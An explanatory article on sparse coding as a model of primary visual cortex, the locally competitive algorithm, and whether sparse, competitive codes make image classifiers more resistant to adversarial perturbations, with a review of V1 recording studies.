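# Sparse coding and resistance to adversarial perturbations in brains, image classifiers and language models

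## Sparse codes and adversarial perturbations

Sparse coding represents an input, such as an image, as a combination of a few patterns drawn from a large stock. Neuroscientists have used it since the 1990s as a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Adversarial perturbations, studied in machine learning, are small changes to an input chosen to make a neural network produce a wrong output, such as the wrong label for a photograph. Some researchers have proposed that sparse codes resist such changes better than the representations inside ordinary networks do. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) made that case for a model of V1 in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, and related proposals concern image classifiers and language models. The general idea is hard to judge because researchers call several quite different things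 "sparse" and because resistance always depends on what the attacker can do.

### Olshausen and Field's model of V1

Many neurons in V1, the simple cells, respond to light and dark bands in one small region of the visual field, at one orientation and within a limited range of widths. The pattern that drives a neuron is its receptive field. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether one coding principle could produce receptive fields like these. They conjectured that any given natural image can be described with a few patterns from a large set, and wrote an algorithm to learn such a set. They trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The vast majority became localised, oriented and limited in scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.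 Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds mutually orthogonal patterns, did not produce patterns like these.

The likeness is weak evidence that V1 uses sparse coding. Paiton and colleagues also trained two simpler networks on natural image patches, one linear and one with a separate nonlinearity for each unit, and both learned oriented filters. The sparse coding model differs from them in how it responds when several patterns fit the same part of an image, which takes some notation to explain.

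The model treats an image as a sum of patterns plus noise:

x = Da + ν

Here x is the image, as a list of P pixel values. D is the dictionary, a matrix whose N columns d₁, …, d_N are the atoms; each atom is itself a pattern of P pixels, scaled to length one. The code a holds one coefficient per atom and stands for the activity of N neurons. The noise ν is Gaussian and stands for whatever the atoms fail to capture. For a given image and dictionary, the code is the a that minimises

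E(a) = ½ ‖x − Da‖₂² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The product Da is the reconstructed image, so the first term is half the squared reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (their L1 norm) multiplied by λ, a positive number that sets how strongly activity is penalized. A larger λ generally gives a code with more zeros and a poorer reconstruction. To learn the dictionary, the algorithm infers codes for many images, adjusts D slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. The 1996 objective function had no ½ and no explicit noise term. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got similar results with all of them.

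*Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm* (Paiton, 2019) gives a full derivation of the two terms from a probabilistic model. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the negative log-probability of the image given the code is ‖x − Da‖₂² / 2σ², up to a constant. If the coefficients are independent and follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, their negative log-probability is proportional to Σ|aᵢ|. Adding the two and multiplying by σ² gives E, so the code that minimises E is the most probable code for the image. Because λ grows with the noise variance, a unit needs stronger evidence to become active when there is more noise.

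Penalizing the absolute value of the coefficients (L1) is a compromise. Counting the non-zero coefficients (L0) would express sparseness more directly, but finding the best code under that count is NP-hard, and in practice requires an intractable search through combinations of atoms. The absolute value keeps the problem convex and still produces exact zeros. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains why with a physical analogy: the L1 penalty pulls a coefficient towards zero with constant force λ, however small the coefficient is, whereas the pull of a squared penalty fades near zero and leaves many small values. However, L1 limits total activity rather than the number of active units. In *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023) found that, at equal sparsity, an L1 model needed about ten times as many units as a model with a penalty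 close to L0 to reconstruct image patches equally well. They conclude that V1 probably uses something closer to L0.

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms (N) than the input has dimensions (P), and the ratio N/P measures how overcomplete it is. Olshausen and Field's dictionary was not overcomplete, with 192 atoms for 256 pixels. Paiton and colleagues measured orientation selectivity in networks with 768 units for 256 pixels, a ratio of 3. Rentzeperis and colleagues cite estimates that about 30 neurons from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, feed a patch of V1 with some 4,000 neurons. They warn that this apparent hundredfold expansion is misleading, since V1 neurons fall into pools that do different jobs. With an overcomplete dictionary, infinitely many codes reconstruct the same image exactly, so the penalty has to select one. The atoms also cannot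 all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap.

### Computing a code and inferring one

An ordinary network layer computes its output in one feedforward pass. Each unit takes the inner product of its weights with the input, subtracts a threshold, and outputs whatever is left above zero, regardless of what the other units are doing. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* shows that if the atoms are mutually orthogonal, thresholding the inner products at λ gives the exact minimiser of E. If the atoms overlap, thresholding doesn't give the minimiser, and the code has to be inferred by solving the minimisation separately for each input. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) predicts that neurons' responses should therefore depart from a purely linear function of the image, because the code uses only the atoms needed to represent the image.

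A two-pixel image can show the difference. Suppose there are three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with λ = 0.1, and the input is (0.6, 0.8), which equals d₃.

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product with the input | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One pass: inner product minus λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Sparse inference | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Inner product with the residual of the sparse code | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

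The feedforward pass switches on all three units. Its reconstruction is 0.5d₁ + 0.7d₂ + 0.9d₃ = (1.04, 1.42), nearly twice the input, because it counts the same light twice. This code has E = 0.499, hardly better than the 0.5 of a code with no activity. The sparse code (0, 0, 0.9) reconstructs (0.54, 0.72) and has E = 0.095. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0) reproduces the input perfectly from d₁ and d₂, but has a higher E of 0.14 because E penalizes its greater total activity.

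The optimality conditions in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) confirm that (0, 0, 0.9) is the minimum of this objective, which statisticians call the lasso. Let r = x − Da be the residual, the part of the input that the code leaves over. A code is optimal if and only if the inner product of r with every active atom is λ times the sign of that atom's coefficient, and its inner product with every inactive atom is between −λ and λ. Here r = (0.06, 0.08). Its inner product with d₃ is 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.1, which equals λ, and its inner products with d₁ and d₂ are 0.06 and 0.08, which are within the permitted range. Only d₃ reaches the limit, so by Tibshirani's second lemma the solution is also unique. The coefficient of d₃ is its inner product with the input minus λ, or 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

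In the last row of the table, d₃ "explains away" d₁ and d₂. On its own, d₁ has support of 0.6 from the image. Once d₃ is active at 0.9, it accounts for 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of that support, and the remaining 0.06 is too little to outweigh the penalty on activity. The support for d₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.08 in the same way. The term "explaining away" comes from probability theory, where evidence for one cause of an observation lowers the probability of a rival cause. *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (2019) connects the mechanism with recordings from monkey V1, in which two stimuli at different places and times set off a wave of suppression that tends to separate their positions. This connection is a reasonable interpretation of the recordings.

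The sparse code is computed over repeated steps. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), one of the methods that Rentzeperis and colleagues compare, starts from zero and alternates between taking a small step down the gradient of the squared error and applying a small threshold. With a step size of 0.5, the code in the example goes to (0.25, 0.35, 0.45), then (0.24, 0.345, 0.46), then (0.232, 0.3385, 0.47). The first step gives half the feedforward answer. After that, activity slowly shifts from d₁ and d₂ to d₃. Olshausen and Field's version is a differential equation, which they interpret in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) as a network in which each unit receives a feedforward input, a recurrent term that depends on its overlap with other active units, and its own pull towards zero. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), the network behind Paiton and colleagues'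 robustness results, works similarly.

Raising the threshold would not let a single pass do the same job. A threshold of 0.85 would silence d₁ and d₂ in the example, but it would also shrink d₃ to 0.15 and miss d₁ in an image that consisted of d₁ at half strength. Training the weights helps, within limits. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code when two or more sources may be active together and the sources outnumber the measurements. They illustrate the proof with three sources and two measurements, the same dimensions as the example above. Whatever the weights, the values that enter the nonlinearity lie on a plane, and no function applied to each unit separately can map them all back to the original three-dimensional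 codes. Deeper encoders can come closer. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) describes LISTA, a network that unrolls a fixed number of ISTA steps into layers and learns their weights, but still identifies iterative optimisation for each input as the usual bottleneck. The importance of competition between units depends on how much the atoms overlap. In tests on synthetic data with known atoms, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that removing the interactions between units made the true dictionary harder to recover as overlap increased.

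This competition may make sparse codes robust. According to *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020), feedforward representations may amplify errors in the input, while iterative optimisation of a sparse objective can be provably insensitive to them. In the example, d₁ and d₂ are inactive by margins of 0.04 and 0.02, so a small enough change to the image cannot activate them. The encoder gap measures this kind of margin. Coherence, the largest overlap between two atoms (0.8 here), affects how quickly the margins shrink as the change grows.

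### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, in which an adversarial example for an input x is an input x′ = x + δ that the classifier gets wrong even though the perturbation δ is small. The attacker accepts any wrong class in an untargeted attack, but chooses the class in advance in a targeted one.

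The size of a perturbation δ is commonly measured by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, or its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any pixel. For δ = (0.03, −0.04), the L2 norm is 0.05 and the L-infinity norm is 0.04. The difference can be much larger on real images. Changing every pixel of a 16 × 16 patch by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.16. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.16 could instead change a single pixel by 0.16. A defence that holds under one norm may well fail under the other, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and its budget, usually written ε.

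Most attacks follow the gradient, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss that is large when the classifier is wrong, starts from x or a random point within ε of it, and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker then takes a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm. For L-infinity that direction is the sign of the gradient, so each pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by α. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attacker projects the point back onto it, which for L-infinity means clipping every pixel's total change to between −ε and ε. The attacker repeats this many times, perhaps a thousand, and the last point is the candidate adversarial example. Some attacks set no limit on the change and look for the smallest one that works. In their classifier experiments, Paiton and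 colleagues let the attack run without a bound until the network gave the wrong label with 90 per cent confidence, then measured how far the image had moved. This distance is a different measurement from accuracy at a fixed ε, and neither can be calculated from the other.

PGD assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which are either the scores for each class or just the final label. A transferred attack may need no access to the target. The attacker builds the perturbation against a substitute model and applies it unchanged to the real one, relying on the fact that different networks tend to share weaknesses. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a defence looks stronger against the white-box attack than against the black-box one,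 the evaluators probably ran the white-box attack badly.

When an attack fails, it gives evidence only of empirical robustness, meaning that this particular search found no adversarial perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been evaluated with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. They circumvented all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. Two of the thirteen relied on some kind of sparseness. Certified robustness is a stronger claim because it rests on a proof that no perturbation below a stated size, the certified radius, can change the predicted class. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) uses the encoder gap to work towards such guarantees for perturbations with bounded L2 norm. A certificate holds even against attacks not yet invented,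 but only for the norm and radius in the theorem, and that radius may be far smaller than the perturbations that matter in practice. A model's true robustness lies between what a proof guarantees and what the best known attack has failed to break.

### Several things called "sparse"

Researchers use "sparse" for at least five properties of a network, and an argument that one of them makes a network robust does not carry over to the others.

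In the loosest sense, a code is sparse if few units are active for any one input. Neuroscientists can hope to measure this in V1, but it leaves open how the activity became sparse. A feedforward layer with high thresholds also has few active units, even though its units don't affect one another. Sparseness in this sense gives no obvious protection by itself, because an attacker can still perturb the input to change the responses of the few active units or to activate those just below threshold.

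In competitive inference, the procedure used in the worked example, overlapping atoms suppress one another until the code minimises E. A robustness argument for this procedure can use the optimality conditions, or the way a unit's response falls as the image moves away from its atom. The argument then depends on the dictionary, on λ, and on whether the network reaches the minimum.

A third kind of network keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues include one such defence, k-winners-take-all, among their thirteen. Units compete here too, but by rank alone, regardless of overlap. With the inner products (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) from the example, k = 1 selects d₃, as sparse inference does. With k = 2, the layer also keeps d₂ at 0.8, although d₃ already accounts for almost everything that d₂ could. The output can also jump when two units near the cut-off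 swap ranks. These jumps disrupt the gradients that PGD uses, so apparent robustness may be gradient masking, where adversarial inputs still exist but the attack fails to find them.

A network has sparse weights when most of its connections are zero, for instance after an engineer has pruned the small ones. Every unit in such a network may still be active for every input, so its code need not be sparse. An argument that sparse weights make a network robust would have to be about how strongly the remaining connections amplify a change in the input, and nothing in the objective E is relevant to that.

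Finally, researchers extract sparse features from networks whose own activations are dense. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations as a sparse combination of dictionary directions. O'Neill and colleagues trained such autoencoders on activations from the language model GPT-2. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats the sparse autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding, with a gap between the code its encoder returns and the best available one. The objective is close to Olshausen and Field's, but the code describes a network already trained for another purpose, and in normal use that network does not use the code to compute its answer. A perturbation could therefore change the model's answer while barely changing the sparse code, or change the code greatly without changing the answer.

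## How competition between neurons changes their response to perturbations

In the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), units with similar atoms inhibit one another. Paiton and colleagues argue that this inhibition changes the shape of a unit's response to images in a way that makes adversarial attacks harder.

### The locally competitive algorithm

Each unit k has an internal state uₖ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aₖ, which is its coefficient in the sparse code. The state changes over time according to

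τ duₖ/dt = bₖ − uₖ − Σₙ≠ₖ Gₖₙ aₙ

The output is uₖ − λ if the state exceeds the threshold λ, and zero otherwise. The constant τ sets the speed of the process.

The feedforward drive bₖ is the inner product of the unit's atom with the image, and it stays constant while the network processes that image. The leak, −uₖ, pulls the state back towards zero, so a unit without competitors would settle at uₖ = bₖ. The last term is the inhibition, in which every active unit n subtracts its output multiplied by Gₖₙ, the overlap between atoms k and n. A unit below threshold has zero output and so inhibits nothing. *The Selectivity and Competition of the Mind's Eye in Visual Perception* (Kim, Daniali and colleagues, 2020) describes the drive as "charging up" the units, with those that match the image best charging fastest, crossing the threshold and then starting to compete.

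Two atoms from the earlier three-atom example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), illustrate the process. Their overlap is 0.6, and λ is again 0.1. For the image (1, 0.4), the drives are 1 and 0.92. If each step moves the states halfway to their current targets, the outputs are 0.40 and 0.36 after one step and 0.54 and 0.47 after two. They settle at 0.64 and 0.44. Without inhibition, they would settle at 0.90 and 0.82.

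Once the states stop changing, the network has solved the sparse coding problem. At that point uₖ equals the drive minus the inhibition, so uₖ − aₖ equals the inner product of dₖ with the residual. This difference is λ for an active unit and at most λ for an inactive one, which are the optimality conditions for E when coefficients cannot be negative. Paiton and colleagues ran a fixed number of steps, 75 for their 768-unit network, so their codes closely approximate the minimum.

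### Flat and bent response surfaces

An iso-response surface is a connected set of images that all produce the same response from one unit. For images with P pixels, it usually has P − 1 dimensions, so it is a line in the two-pixel example and a 255-dimensional surface for a 16 × 16 patch. Researchers examine two-dimensional slices of image space, where the surface appears as a contour, like a line of equal height on a map.

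These surfaces are flat for any unit that applies a pointwise nonlinearity g to a weighted sum of pixels. The unit's response to an image x is g(dₖ·x). If an attacker adds a perturbation δ perpendicular to the atom dₖ, then dₖ·δ is zero and the response does not change, however large δ is. Each surface is therefore flat and perpendicular to dₖ. The choice of g can change the spacing between surfaces but cannot bend them, as *Understanding neurons using response geometry* (2021) illustrates for a rectifier and a sigmoid. That article also adds random noise to a unit's preferred image. A pointwise unit's response stays the same as the noise grows.

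In an LCA, a perturbation perpendicular to one neuron's atom will usually change the drive to other neurons, which pass the change on to the first through inhibition. The table tracks d₁ as the second pixel, which has zero weight in its own atom, gets brighter.

| Image | (1, 0) | (1, 0.05) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward output of d₁ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LCA output of d₁ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
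| LCA output of d₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| First pixel needed to hold the LCA output of d₁ at 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.26 |

The last row traces the contour. It runs straight up until d₃ crosses its threshold, then bends away from the origin, because the image must contain more and more of d₁ to offset the inhibition. Paiton and colleagues call this exo-origin curvature. Contours can also bend towards the origin, which *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons* (Golden, Vilankar and colleagues, 2016) associates with invariance. A neuron that responds equally to an edge whichever side is bright would have contours like that.

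Outward bending is associated with hyperselectivity, the term that *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons* (Vilankar and Field, 2017) uses for how steeply a neuron's response falls as the stimulus departs from the preferred one. Hyperselectivity is separate from which stimulus the neuron prefers. In the table, both versions of d₁ have the same atom, but only the LCA version is hyperselective.

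The equations allow contours to bend inwards as well as outwards. Paiton and colleagues point out that with an overcomplete dictionary, no perturbation is perpendicular to all the atoms, so some drive always changes and the surfaces will generally be curved. This doesn't determine which way they curve. If two atoms have a negative overlap, the inhibition term changes sign and each unit excites the other, which can bend a contour inwards. Measurements are needed to tell whether outward bending dominates in a trained network.

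Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of neurons' responses in three LCAs trained on 16 × 16 patches of natural scenes. The networks had 512, 1,024 and 2,560 units, making them 2, 4 and 10 times overcomplete. In each network, they picked 100 neurons at random and examined 600 planes per neuron. One axis of each plane was the neuron's own atom. The second axis was the part of another atom perpendicular to the first in 300 planes, and a random perpendicular direction in the other 300. They used 900 images per plane, or 54 million per network. They then fitted one quadratic curve to the contour at half the neuron's maximum response, and another to the way the response fell along a perpendicular line.

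The contours bent outwards in nearly all the planes relevant to the data, and the responses fell off accordingly. The curvature was weaker in the random planes. It grew with overcompleteness, though the 2-times and 4-times overcomplete networks differed little. According to the appendix to Paiton and colleagues (2020), the fits used one side of the neuron's axis and mirrored it, so they can't show whether the opposite perturbation has the same effect. In the two-atom example it doesn't, since darkening the second pixel below zero leaves d₁ at 0.90.

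*Towards a unified geometry of non-linearities in visual neurons*, a talk abstract, however, reports that most neurons have flat surfaces along the vast majority of dimensions. This may be compatible with the findings of Paiton and colleagues. Every plane they tested contained the neuron's own atom, which makes competition more likely than in a completely random plane, and they counted even slight curves. Their finding of curvature in nearly all planes therefore doesn't show strong protection in every direction.

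### Selectivity to gratings and natural patches

If the surfaces bend outwards, LCA neurons should respond to a narrower range of stimuli than feedforward units with similar atoms. Paiton and colleagues first tested this with gratings, the striped patterns that physiologists use to study V1. They compared an LCA with their two simpler networks, one linear and one with a sigmoid nonlinearity. For each neuron, they chose the stripe width that best matched its weights, then presented 16 orientations at 8 phases each. They measured selectivity by circular variance, which is 0 for a neuron that responds to a single orientation and 1 for a neuron that responds equally to all. The LCA neurons were the most selective. Differences in preferred stripe width did not explain the result, and adding more units to the LCA affected selectivity much less than the type of nonlinearity did.

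Gratings are a limited test of the theory, as the paper acknowledges. A very elongated linear filter can be narrowly tuned to gratings while its contours stay straight, and a high-contrast image with no orientation may drive it as strongly as a fainter grating. So Paiton and colleagues also used natural image patches. They gave a linear network the same weights as the LCA and counted, for each neuron, the patches that evoked at least half of its maximum response. LCA neurons reached that threshold for fewer patches, and those patches lay at a smaller angle to the neuron's atom.

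Matching the weights rules out better learned filters as the sole explanation for the LCA's results. It doesn't isolate the effect of competition, however, because the linear neurons had no threshold. Subtracting the threshold λ from every response would by itself reduce the number of patches that reach half the maximum. A stricter comparison would have used a feedforward unit with the same weights and threshold.

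### From bent surfaces to attacks

Paiton and colleagues prove some of the steps linking selectivity to robustness and conjecture others. They begin with an attacker who wants to raise the response f of a single neuron. Gradient ascent, by definition, moves the image along the gradient ∇f. Projected gradient descent under an L-infinity limit follows ∇f only roughly, because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Paiton and colleagues predict that attacks that don't use gradients will behave similarly, since they must also change the responses of individual neurons, but say that this needs more analysis.

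The gradient of a neuron's response is perpendicular to its iso-response surface. Along any path γ(t) within the surface, the response f(γ(t)) is constant, so its derivative with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative equals ∇f · γ′(t), so the gradient is perpendicular to every direction the path can take. This holds for any neuron wherever its response has a gradient, which in an LCA is everywhere except at the corners where some unit crosses its threshold.

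The shape of the surface therefore determines the direction of the attack. If the surface is flat, the gradient points along the atom everywhere, and the attack adds the atom to the image without changing the rest. If the surface bends outwards, the gradient tilts towards the atom's axis. The gradient for d₁ at the image (1, 0.4) is (1, −0.75), so the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, removing the part of the image that supports d₃. When the second pixel falls to 0.05, d₃ stops responding and the attack continues parallel to d₁. Such an attack makes the image more like the neuron's preferred pattern.

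This step depends on the accuracy of the curvature measurements. In the 2019 thesis that preceded the paper, Paiton says that the attack directions cannot be derived analytically for networks with competition, and estimates them from measured contours instead. The contrast with ordinary networks is also limited, because the proof of flatness covers only a single layer, and several pointwise layers in a row can produce curved surfaces. Paiton trained a deep autoencoder with rectified units and a 64-unit bottleneck, and found both outward and inward curvature. When an attack maximised the activation of one of its hidden units, the reconstruction lost the original digit and came to resemble that unit's preferred stimulus. The same attack on an LCA strengthened one feature and left most of the digit intact.

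Extending this argument from one neuron to a classifier takes a further assumption, because an attacker who wants a wrong label will raise some neurons and lower others rather than target a particular one. Paiton and colleagues argue plausibly, but do not prove, that each neuron the attack raises still pulls the perturbation towards that neuron's atom, and that because the atoms come from the data, the perturbation should look like parts of real images and be meaningful to an observer. They expect the effect to depend on how well the atoms cover the data and how much the classifier relies on particular neurons. They also predict that a single LCA layer will help less when the classifier above it is deeper or the images are more complicated.

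The claim that successful perturbations must also be larger is a conjecture too. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly address size, but they believe the extra constraint on direction forces the attack to go further. The two-atom example gives some reason for doubt. At (1, 0.4), the gradient for d₁ has length 1.25, compared with 1 for a feedforward unit with the same atom. An attacker can therefore raise the LCA unit's activation by 0.1 with a perturbation of L2 norm 0.08, while the feedforward unit requires 0.1. More generally, while the set of active units stays fixed, the length of an active unit's gradient is 1 divided by the distance between its atom and the closest combination of the other active atoms. That distance is never more than 1, so the gradient's length is never less than 1.

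However, the LCA unit starts at a lower level, 0.64, and it takes a perturbation of 0.21 to raise it to 0.90, where the feedforward unit already is. Competition therefore means that a larger perturbation is needed to reach a given level of activity, even though it makes activity easier to change by a given amount. A classifier trained on the code can adapt its weights to the lower levels, so the geometry of single neurons is not enough to determine which effect dominates in a whole network.

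### The attack experiments

Paiton and colleagues tested whole networks on MNIST, a standard set of labelled handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs in ten classes. They converted the photographs to greyscale and cropped them to 28 × 28 pixels. Some networks had an LCA as their first layer, trained without labels, and a classifier that read its output. The control networks had an ordinary feedforward first layer and learned entirely from labels. They paired each LCA network with a control that had the same number of trainable weights. For each dataset, they used two first-layer sizes and classifiers with one or two layers, making eight pairs.

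On unperturbed MNIST images, every network was between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 56 to 69 per cent for the LCA networks and from 61 to 71 per cent for the controls, and the control was more accurate in every pair.

The white-box attack was the unbounded one mentioned earlier. It ran until the network assigned 90 per cent confidence to a wrong label. Paiton and colleagues chose that label at random for each of 10,000 test images, allowed up to 500 gradient steps, and kept pixel values between 0 and 1. They measured distance as the mean squared difference between the original and final images.

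The comparison is fair only if 90 per cent confidence means the same thing in both networks. A classifier turns its final scores into confidences, and dividing all the scores by a constant changes the confidences without changing any label. A network with small scores could therefore need a very large perturbation to reach 90 per cent while being no harder to fool. To correct for this, Paiton and colleagues chose a constant for each network so that, within a pair, confidence matched accuracy about equally well on the test set. This control is sensible, but a match on ordinary images doesn't guarantee a match on adversarial ones.

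Fooling the LCA networks took larger perturbations on average in all but one of the comparisons. The advantage was clearest on MNIST with a single-layer classifier, and it shrank with the deeper classifier and on CIFAR-10, as Paiton and colleagues had predicted. In the MNIST attacks, an observer could usually recognise the target digit more easily in the images that fooled the LCA network. In one example, a 1 that the network came to classify as a 3 had begun to look like a 3. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations differed between the two kinds of network, but neither set resembled the target class. The paper has no numerical measure of how meaningful a perturbation was. The thesis has a partial measure for autoencoders. Over 800 images, attacks on an LCA ended closer in angle to an image of the target class than attacks on a sparse autoencoder did.

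More overcomplete LCA layers were not clearly more robust, contrary to what the theory predicts. Adding atoms increased curvature, and more curvature should mean more robustness. Paiton and colleagues suspect that they did not add enough atoms, because curvature differed little between layers that were 2 and 4 times overcomplete. They may be right, but the proposed link between curvature and robustness then still lacks a direct test in these networks.

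The distance to 90 per cent confidence can rank two networks in the opposite order from accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. Suppose one network changes its label at a distance of 1.0 from an image and reaches 90 per cent confidence in the wrong label at 1.5, while a second changes its label at 0.8 and reaches 90 per cent at 2.5. The second network looks much more robust by the measure that Paiton and colleagues used, but an attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.9 can fool only the second network. A network whose confidence rises slowly beyond the boundary between two classes will do well on the 90 per cent measure wherever the boundary lies. Paiton and colleagues state that they did not assess how competition affects the location of that boundary.

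A few images that are very hard to attack can raise the mean distance, whereas accuracy at a fixed budget depends on how many images have an adversarial perturbation within that budget. The main attack also did not look for the smallest perturbation that would work, so the distances it found are only upper limits on that minimum. Paiton and colleagues therefore ran a second attack, devised by Carlini and Wagner, which penalises the size of the perturbation. It found smaller perturbations, and the LCA network kept its advantage, but they ran it only on the smaller two-layer MNIST networks. They also inspected the gradients by hand for signs of gradient masking, and acknowledge that they did not carry out every recommended check.

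Even if the advantage is real, these experiments do not show that competition alone causes it, because the two first layers also learned differently, one from images and the other from labels. An experiment in Paiton's thesis comes closer to isolating competition. Paiton trained versions of LISTA, the unrolled feedforward network, with 5, 20 and 50 layers until their codes were about equally close to those of an LCA. Classifiers on the LISTA codes were easier to attack than a classifier on the LCA code, and adding layers made no difference. Producing a similar code on ordinary images was apparently not enough to get the same protection.

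Whether the code has to be sparse is less clear. In 2018, Schott and colleagues reported robustness on MNIST with a defence that also infers a code separately for each image, by searching for the one that best reconstructs it. Their codes were dense and had fewer dimensions than the image. Paiton and colleagues show in their appendix that each coefficient in that system depends on the others during inference, as in an LCA, even though no threshold silences any of them. They suggest that the common factor is reconstructing the input, in which case sparseness would be one of several ways to get the benefit.

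## What recordings from visual cortex show about sparseness and robustness

Recordings from visual cortex support, with qualifications, the claim that V1 uses a sparse code, but they have made it doubtful that people are unaffected by the perturbations that mislead image classifiers. Much of the appeal of sparse coding as a defence comes from these two claims, which together suggest that sparseness makes vision robust. Other properties of V1 could account for whatever robustness vision does have.

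### How sparse V1 is

In calcium imaging, neurons glow when they are active, so a microscope can record hundreds of them at once. Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, used it to record V1 in mice viewing natural images, with a median of 560 cells in each field of view. About 85 per cent of the cells responded to at least one image, but only 2.5 per cent responded to any particular one. A grating drifting in a single direction activated 12.5 per cent of the cells, so the sparse response to each image was not simply due to unresponsive cells.

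Yoshida and Ohki then reconstructed the images from the activity by linear regression. About 20 cells were enough for the best reconstruction, and adding the weakly responding cells made it worse. The reconstructions were rough (their median pixel correlation with the originals was 0.33) but stable. When the same image appeared again, a different mix of cells responded (single trials had a correlation of 0.40 with the average pattern), yet the reconstruction hardly changed (a correlation of 0.85). Cells with overlapping receptive fields compensated for one another, and removing even the most responsive cell reduced performance by only about 5 per cent.

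This robustness to unreliable neurons differs from adversarial robustness. The errors of individual cells were almost independent, so they tended to cancel when the cells were pooled. An adversarial perturbation changes the image itself and can push many cells in a coordinated direction. When it does, pooling doesn't help.

The code looks even sparser in awake macaques. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues showed two monkeys 2,250 natural images while imaging about 1,000 neurons in each. On average, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the neurons responded to an image at more than half their own maximum. This figure isn't comparable with the 2.5 per cent in mice, because Yoshida and Ohki counted weaker responses too. It also depends on the size of the image set, because a larger set is more likely to include an image that drives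 a neuron unusually hard, which raises the half-maximum threshold for its responses to all the other images.

The weaker responses also carry information. Using all the responses, a decoder could identify which of the 2,250 images one monkey was viewing 54 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 28 per cent with only the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses, and it needed the strongest 40 per cent to come close to full performance. Macaque V1 therefore has a few strong responses and many weak but informative ones, whereas most coefficients in the sparse coding model are exactly zero.

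Electrode recordings show less sparseness. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues analysed 453 neurons from macaque V1. They fitted a deep network to each neuron's responses, used it to predict the response to 1.2 million images, and measured how skewed the predictions were. The skew is high when only a few images drive a neuron strongly. The neurons ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse at all, with a substantial number at the non-sparse end. Many of those fired steadily at a blank grey screen, and images could lower their firing below that baseline or raise it. The same was true in V4, a later visual area, and in mice.

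Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Tang and colleagues imaged a single superficial layer, where they think electrodes have trouble isolating the small, densely packed cells, while Karantzas and colleagues sampled neurons at many depths. Calcium imaging also measures changes from a baseline, so it can miss steady firing. An older electrode study, *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements*, raises the possibility that natural scenes make excitatory cells sparser but not inhibitory ones. V1 most likely contains a very sparse population, at least near its surface, alongside many neurons that a sparse coding model describes poorly, since an LCA unit is silent below threshold and has no baseline firing for an image to suppress.

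Receptive fields offer indirect evidence about what kind of sparseness V1 might use. All the sparseness penalties that Rentzeperis and colleagues tried produced oriented receptive fields, so orientation alone doesn't distinguish between them. V1 also contains a mixture of sharply and broadly tuned cells. With about twice as many units as input dimensions, penalties close to L0 reproduced this mixture while reconstructing the image well. The L1 penalty reproduced it only when the code was so sparse that the reconstruction was poor. These results only modestly support an L0-like code in V1, because the study compared general characteristics rather than fitting recorded responses.

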